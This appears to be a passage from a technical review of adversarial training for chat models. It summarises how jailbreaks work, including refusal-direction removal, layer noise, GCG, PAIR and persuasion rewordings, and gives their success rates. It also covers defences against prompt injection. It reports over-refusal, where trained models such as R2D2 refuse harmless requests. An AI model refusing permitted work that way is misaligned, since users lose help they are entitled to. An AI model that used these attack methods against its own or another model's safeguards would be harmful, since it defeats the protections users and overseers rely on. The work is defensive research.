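Latent training concentrated refusal in two directions, the opposite of what Abbas and colleagues had expected. They conclude that this makes a latent-trained model more vulnerable to an attack built from its own features. The evidence is weak, because the 3.5-point gap between the latent-trained model and the original could be due to chance with 520 prompts. The gap between the latent-trained model and the embedding-trained model is far too large to be due to chance. The refusal direction taken from the latent-trained model was also the most effective against all three models.

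Concentration alone doesn't explain these results. The largest change is that the next direction's share quadrupled, and an attack that removes only one direction should leave some of that share behind.

Training can also use this attack as its inner loop. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) simulates jailbreaks by removing the refusal feature and trains the model to resist harmful requests while that feature is missing. A second stage calibrates the model to reject fewer harmless prompts.

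### Perturbations that imitate a paraphrase

Chat models can answer the same question well or badly depending on its wording, and latent training may also help with this everyday fault. Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, measured the effect of wording on 100 questions with ten paraphrases each. For Llama 2, the paraphrase that got the worst answer tended to lie further from the original question in the hidden layers than the other paraphrases, but the correlation between that distance and the drop in quality was only 0.36.

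Their method looks for a perturbation that acts like a distant paraphrase. Instead of fixing a radius and raising the loss, it limits the change in the loss and makes the perturbation as large as possible:

maximise ‖δ‖ subject to |perturbed loss − original loss| ≤ ε

PGD can't enforce this limit by shrinking δ, so the method subtracts a penalty from the objective and raises its weight whenever the loss moves more than ε from its original value. The model then trains on the perturbed features. Limiting the loss avoids having to choose a radius in meaningless units, but it also keeps the perturbation from doing much harm. If the original loss per token is 1.20 and ε is 0.05, the typical probability of the next token can fall only from 30.1% to 28.7%, so the outer loop has little to correct.

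The gains are correspondingly small. Fu and Barez measure how often a grader preferred the model's answer to GPT-4's, using the worst wording of each question. For Llama 3, the rate was 1.4% with ordinary fine-tuning and 2.0% with both their method and untargeted latent training. Training for consistency across real paraphrases reached 3.1%. A separate table lists 5.0% for their method on the same model and benchmark, so results vary more between experiments than between methods in the main comparison. The gain was larger after further training on preferences, with an average over all wordings of 31.5% instead of 24.6%.

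### Random noise as large as the features

Random noise in the hidden layers of image classifiers had done little for accuracy or robustness. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict this in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*. They added random noise to one layer of a chat model while it answered harmful requests, and safety training often failed. On the Llama 3.1 chat model, the attack succeeded for 41% of requests at the most vulnerable layer, and for 96% when success at any layer counted. Noise built from the gradient of a harmful reply raised the success rate at the most vulnerable layer to 82%.

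Gu and colleagues call such perturbations small, but they are not. Before adding the noise, they rescale it to have the same mean μ and standard deviation σ as the d features it will disturb. Its length then follows:

‖noise‖² = d · (μ² + σ²) = ‖features‖²

The noise has the same magnitude as the feature vector, whereas the earlier image experiments matched random noise to the size of a much smaller adversarial perturbation. The attacker also had about thirty attempts at each request, one per layer, to reach the 96% figure, and the model that judged the replies agreed with people only 79% of the time.

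For requests where the attack had worked, their defence adds fresh noise of the same kind at the vulnerable layer and trains the model to give its original safe reply. After 20 training steps, the researchers blend the new weights with the old ones, using as much of the new as they can without lowering the model's score on a common-sense test by more than five points. On held-out requests, the attack's success around the most vulnerable layer fell from 57% to 22% for the smaller Llama 3.2 chat model, from 29% to 9% for Qwen 2.5 and from 35% to 28% for Llama 3.1.

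Training on noise unsurprisingly makes a model better at resisting that noise. This doesn't conflict with the image results, which concern attacks that search for a harmful direction. Gu and colleagues don't report testing the trained models against their own gradient attack or comparing noise training with adversarial training.

Ordinary harmful requests, without any noise, are a fairer test. On one collection of these requests, the share that succeeded fell after training from 62.8% to 15.7% for the Qwen chat model, but only from 37.1% to 33.4% for the Llama 3.1 chat model. Even the large drop may have little to do with the noise used in training, because the model was also trained on safe replies for 20 steps. The experiment didn't include a run with the same replies and no noise, so the effect of the noise can't be separated from the effect of the replies.

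## Low-cost embedding-space training of chat models, 2024 to 2026

Perturbing only the word embeddings is simpler than attacking several hidden layers, and FreeLB did this earlier for text classifiers. Since 2024, several groups have trained chat models this way. This training takes hundreds of times fewer passes through the network than training on adversarial text. It makes some text attacks much less successful, but attacks that reword the request often still work.

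Embedding attacks on chat models take less compute than token attacks because they don't have to search through tokens. They usually still take about ten steps, whereas researchers working on image classifiers reduced compute by cutting the attack from seven steps to one.

### Why adversarial text is slow to find

For text, the gradient only indicates which token swaps might help, so the attack has to test them. GCG, which uses gradients to search for text to add to a prompt, runs the model on about 512 candidate prompts at every step and keeps the best. A full attack of 500 steps takes about 250,000 forward passes for one harmful request.

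R2D2, which trains on GCG prompts, uses only five attack steps per update. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) counted 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes for each adversarial example in R2D2. Their own embedding attack takes ten forward and ten backward passes, about 128 times fewer in total. A full R2D2 training run takes 165.6 million passes. Their two methods take 552,960 and 234,000, which is 299 and 708 times fewer. These ratios exceed 128 because the new methods also attack fewer examples, about 23,000 and 6,200 instead of 64,000.

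Text attacks have become faster since then but are still slow. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) estimate in *SecPO*, a study of attacks on AI agents, that the fastest gradient-based text attacks take about one GPU-minute per example. At that speed, one pass through their 19,157 training examples would take about 320 GPU-hours.

### One attack, two training objectives

The attack by Xhonneux and colleagues adds a vector to the embedding of every token in a harmful request x. Each step makes a chosen harmful reply more likely:

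δ ← δ + α · sign( ∇ log P(harmful reply | x + δ) )

The perturbation added to each token's embedding can be no longer than ε, which is set relative to the average length of the model's embeddings. For Mistral-7B, ε is 0.05. The model then learns to answer "Sorry, I can't do that" despite the perturbation.

Their first training method, CAT, minimises

−½ · log P(refusal | x + δ) + ½ · log P(harmful reply | x + δ) − log P(good reply | harmless prompt)

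The second term can fall without limit as the harmful reply becomes less likely. In early experiments it dominated training, and the models stopped answering harmless requests. The researchers therefore almost switched off the first two terms once they fell below set thresholds, and trained on seven harmless conversations for every harmful request.

The second method, CAPO, needs no harmless conversations. It compares the model under attack with the original model P₀, which sees the unperturbed request:

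h = log[ P(refusal | x + δ) / P₀(refusal | x) ] − log[ P(harmful reply | x + δ) / P₀(harmful reply | x) ]

loss = ( h − 1/(2β) )²

With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2. If the original model was ten times as likely to refuse as to give the harmful reply, the target ratio for the trained model is 10 · e² ≈ 74, even under attack. Exceeding this target raises the loss again, so training has a stopping point. Feeding the perturbed request to the original model as well made training unstable.

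### Robustness and refusals

Xhonneux and colleagues trained low-rank adapters for five chat models with two to seven billion parameters. They tested each model on 40 harmful requests, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points. AutoDAN evolves readable jailbreak prompts, and PAIR uses another model to rewrite the request. The last column shows how many of 40 harmless instructions the model answered.

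| Model | Training | GCG success | AutoDAN success | PAIR success | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | Original | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 65% |
| Phi-3-mini | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Gemma 2B | Original | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 100% |
| Gemma 2B | CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% | 100% |
| Gemma 2B | CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | Original | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% |
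| Mistral-7B | CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B | CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% | 99% |
| Zephyr-7B | R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 42.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | Original | 42.5% | 10% | 0% | 97.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | CAT | 5% | 0% | 0% | 95% |

CAT and CAPO made GCG much less successful against every model, although neither method trains on GCG prompts. They were less effective against PAIR, which still succeeded against Mistral 77.5% of the time, and CAT did not change PAIR's success rate on Phi-3.

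The gains come from the embedding attack. Fine-tuning Gemma and Phi-3 with a similar preference loss but no attack changed GCG's success rate by only 2.5 points, lowering it for one model and raising it for the other. An embedding attack of unlimited size broke every model, as expected if the models do not mask gradients.

The researchers also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under the embedding attack and its loss under GCG, and suggest using the embedding attack as a faster substitute for GCG. Their p-value of 0.0075 matches a correlation of that size with only four data points, and all the models were versions of Gemma trained with CAPO. The result is weak evidence that the correlation holds for other models or for attacks that reword a request.

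Standard benchmarks can hide excessive refusals because testers usually run them without the chat template, the markup that formats a prompt as a conversation. When Xhonneux and colleagues added the template to 5,700 MMLU questions, the R2D2 model refused 308 and the CAT version of Zephyr refused 217, while the original Zephyr refused none. R2D2 had apparently learned to refuse requests based on their phrasing, since it refused "Tell me a story" but complied with a politely worded request for bomb-making instructions.

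### A single attack step

Eight attack steps take about two-thirds of the computation in latent adversarial training, according to *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*. Cutting them to one would therefore save nearly 60% of the total. In image classifiers, single-step training can cause catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks.

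Xhonneux and colleagues tried single-step training once, using CAPO on Gemma with a step as long as the radius. It reduced GCG's success rate from 70% to 7.5%, while ten-step training reduced it to 17.5%, a difference of only four requests. General ability fell slightly more with single-step training than with ten-step training.

They attacked this model only with GCG. A low success rate makes total collapse unlikely, but GCG relies on gradients and can fail when those gradients are misleading. A proper check would run a multi-step embedding attack on the model at intervals during training. Neither this experiment nor any result reported in the later work below includes such a check, so it is unknown whether single-step training can collapse in a chat model.

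The CAPO runs might also have avoided a collapse in robustness because they lasted only 360 weight updates. In Pan's experiments with image classifiers, robustness disappeared after roughly 7,000 updates.

### Perturbing reworded requests

An embedding attack stays close to the original request, whereas a person can reword it completely. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, combined the two. In about half of the training batches, their method first replaces each harmful request with a version rewritten by another model, using one of 40 persuasion strategies. It then runs the embedding attack around the new text. The permitted inputs are

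x′ + δ, where x′ is a rewording of x and ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε

In the other batches it attacks the original request, as CAT does. The table shows results for Zephyr-7B. PAP is the attack that supplied the rewordings. "Any attack" is the share of 40 requests for which the plain request or at least one of six attacks succeeded. The harmless requests come from XSTest, a set of 250 that overcautious models tend to refuse.

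| Training | PAP | PAIR | GCG | Any attack | Harmless answered | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85% | 100% | 98.8% | – |
| R2D2 | 65% | 7.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 33.6% | $192 |
| CAT | 40% | 42.5% | 5% | 70% | 50.8% | $20 |
| Rewordings only | 2.5% | 15% | 55% | 77.5% | 94.0% | $9 |
| Rewordings and CAT, in separate batches | 2.5% | 15% | 10% | 22.5% | 47.2% | – |
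| MixAT | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 15% | 74.0% | $11 |
| MixAT with some GCG prompts | 0% | 5% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% | $80 |

CAT nearly stopped GCG, but many rewordings still worked, and training on rewordings had the opposite result. Alternating between the two methods fixed most of both weaknesses. Perturbing the rewordings as well reduced the worst-case rate further, from 22.5% to 15% (the paper's text gives 12.5%), a difference of only three requests. The increase in harmless requests answered was clearer.

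MixAT took less time to train than CAT because it ran for 300 steps instead of 760, although each step took about 50% longer on the same hardware. It also needed new rewordings as the model changed during training. When Dékány and colleagues instead generated all the attacks in advance on the original model, the worst-case attack success rate roughly doubled, reaching 25% for Zephyr and 52.5% for Llama 3.

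The PAIR results contradict those of 2024. Xhonneux and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded 60% of the time against R2D2 and 10% against CAT. In the later tests, it succeeded 7.5% of the time against R2D2 and 42.5% against CAT. Both groups used the released R2D2 model, so the attack's set-up must matter a great deal. A single PAIR figure from either paper is therefore a poor guide to which method is safer.

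On larger or newer models, MixAT kept its advantage in robustness, but the models trained with it refused more harmless requests. For Llama 3 trained with MixAT, at least one attack succeeded on 25% of harmful requests, compared with 82.5% for CAT. The MixAT model answered only 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 48.4% for CAT and 98% for the original model. For a released Llama 3 with targeted latent training, at least one attack succeeded on 40% of harmful requests, and the model answered 63.6% of the harmless ones. Dékány and colleagues could not reproduce that robustness with the public code, and the attack success rate for their own version was 67.5%.

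### A theory based on in-context learning

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, asked why perturbing embeddings should protect against attacks on the input. They studied a much simpler model and task. The prompt contains N worked examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), where yᵢ is a weighted sum of the entries of xᵢ, followed by a new x whose y the model must predict. The weights differ from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer them from the examples, which is known as in-context learning.

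The model has a single layer of linear attention, which is attention without the softmax step that normally turns scores into weights. An embedding matrix W first converts each xᵢ into W·xᵢ. Training perturbs every embedded example by at most ε. The test instead perturbs the last M examples before embedding, by at most ρ each, to imitate an attack that adds text to the end of a prompt.

Fu and Wang solve the training problem exactly, after replacing the worst-case loss with a simpler upper bound. The solution is easiest to see when x is a single number with variance 1, W is a single number w and the prompt has many examples. The trained model then multiplies the correct prediction by

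w² / (w² + ε²)

With w = 1 and no perturbation in training, the factor is 1. With ε = 1, it is ½, so a change in the examples moves the prediction half as far, but the prediction is also half as large as it should be. As ε grows, the model tends towards always predicting zero, which no attacker can change but is useless.

For the general case, they prove that the error under attack is at most

C · (1 + M·ρ²/N²) · (σ₁⁴ + σ₂⁴ + … ) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + a constant

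The σ are the singular values of W, which measure how much it stretches its input in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. The radius ε appears only in the denominator, so increasing it lowers the bound. Scaling up W can again offset the effect of ε. When W is a single number w and ε = 1, the fraction rises from 1/2 at w = 1 to 16/17 at w = 2.

Fu and Wang consider this an explanation of why embedding-space training works on language models, but it leaves out the main difficulty. The attacker in their model moves the input by a small continuous amount, whereas a jailbreak replaces whole words and may end up far from the original request. The constant in the bound also never vanishes, so the theorem cannot guarantee a small error.

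The bound suggests that singular values should be neither very large nor very small. Fu and Wang therefore add a penalty on their spread to CAT's loss:

β · Σ (σᵢ − average σ)²

On Llama 2, this method lowered GCG's success rate from 23.6% to 15.6% and PAIR's from 13.4% to 4.6%, with little change in the quality of ordinary replies. On Vicuna-7B, attacks became somewhat more successful, but a grader preferred the model's replies to those of an older model 65.1% of the time, up from 36.7%. On Llama 3.1, that preference rate fell from 45.7% to 29.7%, and the attack results were mixed.

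These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the penalty, because the new method also gives the adversarial loss a weight of 0.1 instead of CAT's 0.5. The lower weight alone could make a model less robust and more helpful, as happened with Vicuna. Varying β between 0.2 and 1 had no consistent effect. Fu and Wang suspect that the optimiser cancels out such changes, but it may be that the penalty has little effect.

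### Cheaper training steps and harder examples

*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* reduces the computation in latent training in two ways. The method freezes the network and trains only a small low-rank correction to the hidden features, which has 0.0118% as many trainable parameters as the full model. It also computes the attack on a smaller copy of the model, which omits the least important quarter of the neurons in the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process tokens separately. The perturbation computed on this copy still works on the full model.

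Together these changes cut the computation per step by 29.6%, with a moderate loss of robustness. The correction has to cover a window of tokens at the end of the text, because attention carries the perturbation from earlier tokens into the last one, and correcting the last token alone fails. The experiments used language models as classifiers, so they do not show how a chat model's replies would change.

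Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, leave the attack as it is and change how training combines the losses. Their method, WARDEN, replaces the average adversarial loss with

(λ + κ) · log( average of exp( L / (λ + κ) ) ) + λ · r

where L is the loss on one attacked example. The formula comes from asking for the worst average loss when the examples may be reweighted within a limit r, measured by KL divergence. The constant κ keeps the calculation stable, and λ adjusts during training. Suppose that four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5. If λ + κ is 10, the hardest example gets 33% of the weight in the update. If λ + κ is 1, it gets 95%.

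WARDEN helped most where the original method failed most often. With CAPO, it lowered the average attack success rate from 44.1% to 20.6% on Mistral and from 22.6% to 12.1% on Zephyr. With CAT on Mistral, the rate fell from 10.0% to 5.6%. With MixAT on Zephyr, it fell from 1.25%, or two successes in 160 attempts, to zero. One version of WARDEN with CAT stopped every attack on Llama 3, but the model answered only 65% of simple harmless requests.

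These averages cover plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. They leave out rewording attacks such as PAP and PAIR, which succeeded against CAT far more often than GCG did in the tests by Dékány and colleagues. It is therefore unclear whether reweighting narrows the gap between embeddings and text.

### A negative result for prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in the emails, web pages or files that an AI agent reads on a user's behalf. Chen and colleagues wanted a model that carries out the user's task and ignores such instructions. The baseline is preference training (DPO) on fixed text. Each example contains an injected instruction, a preferred reply that does the user's task and a rejected reply that follows the injection.

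They tested whether an embedding attack would improve on this for Llama 3.1 8B. The attack added ten embeddings, initialized as common words such as "the" and "and", to the injected text. Five or ten gradient steps adjusted these embeddings to make the rejected reply more likely, and then the model took a DPO step. The ten embeddings went into random gaps, between sentences or at the end of the injection.

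The test used 9,160 examples and six fixed wordings of each injection. An injection counted as successful if any of the six worked. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and AlpacaEval measures how well a model follows ordinary instructions. The last row shows results for DPO on injections that another model had improved over 240 attempts each.

| Injections in training | Attack success | MMLU-Pro | AlpacaEval |
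|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.1% | 46.5% | 23.7% |
| Fixed text | 1.8% | 46.7% | 24.0% |
| Embeddings in random gaps, 5 steps | 7.0% | 45.3% | 18.3% |
| Embeddings in random gaps, 10 steps | 4.4% | 40.4% | 17.2% |
| Embeddings between sentences, 5 steps | 3.3% | 45.2% | 18.4% |
| Embeddings between sentences, 10 steps | 2.2% | 25.9% | 16.9% |
| Embeddings at the end, 5 steps | 4.4% | 46.7% | 19.6% |
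| Embeddings at the end, 10 steps | 2.2% | 38.9% | 17.0% |
| Improved text | 2.3% | 46.2% | 19.4% |

Training with any of the six embedding attacks gave worse security than training with fixed text. More attack steps improved security wherever the embeddings were placed, but seriously damaged general ability. With embeddings between sentences, ten steps reduced the MMLU-Pro score to 25.9%. Chen and colleagues dropped embedding attacks and used text for the rest of their work.

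The damage to general ability is strong evidence against these six configurations. The attack success rates are weaker evidence, because the test used fixed injections much like those in the baseline's training data. Attacks that adapt to the model are far more dangerous, and three of them succeeded against the baseline 84.6% to 95.1% of the time. Chen and colleagues do not report adaptive attacks on the models trained with embedding perturbations.

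The fixed test would also have undervalued the paper's own method, training on improved text with DPO. On that test, attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against the model trained this way, slightly more often than against the baseline or the models trained with the two best embedding attacks. But under one adaptive attack, the success rate was 29.2%, compared with 89.1% for the baseline.

One possible cause of the difference from the jailbreak results is that refusing doesn't help against prompt injection, where the model must still complete the user's task. A model can resist jailbreaks by refusing anything that looks harmful, and the XSTest results suggest that models trained with CAT partly do this. To resist prompt injection, a model must treat the same sentence as a command in one place and as text in another, and training it to refuse can't teach that.

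The training objective may matter as much. DPO keeps the model close to the undefended model's behaviour on the injected input, which is the behaviour that training should remove. CAPO instead uses the original model's behaviour on the unperturbed request. Chen and colleagues made a similar change in their loss, SecPO, which uses the undefended model's behaviour only on the clean input. With improved text, SecPO reduced the success rate of the same adaptive attack from 29.2% to 12.3%. Chen and colleagues did not combine SecPO with embedding attacks.

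The attacks also differed. CAT shifts every token of a request within a small radius, while the injection experiments added ten free embeddings with no stated limit on their size. More steps let these embeddings move further, so general ability may have fallen at ten steps because the model was training on states no text could produce. The text around the embeddings was a fixed, simple injection. In the jailbreak experiments, Dékány and colleagues got their best results by perturbing text that was already a strong attack, and Chen and colleagues did not try this with their improved injections.
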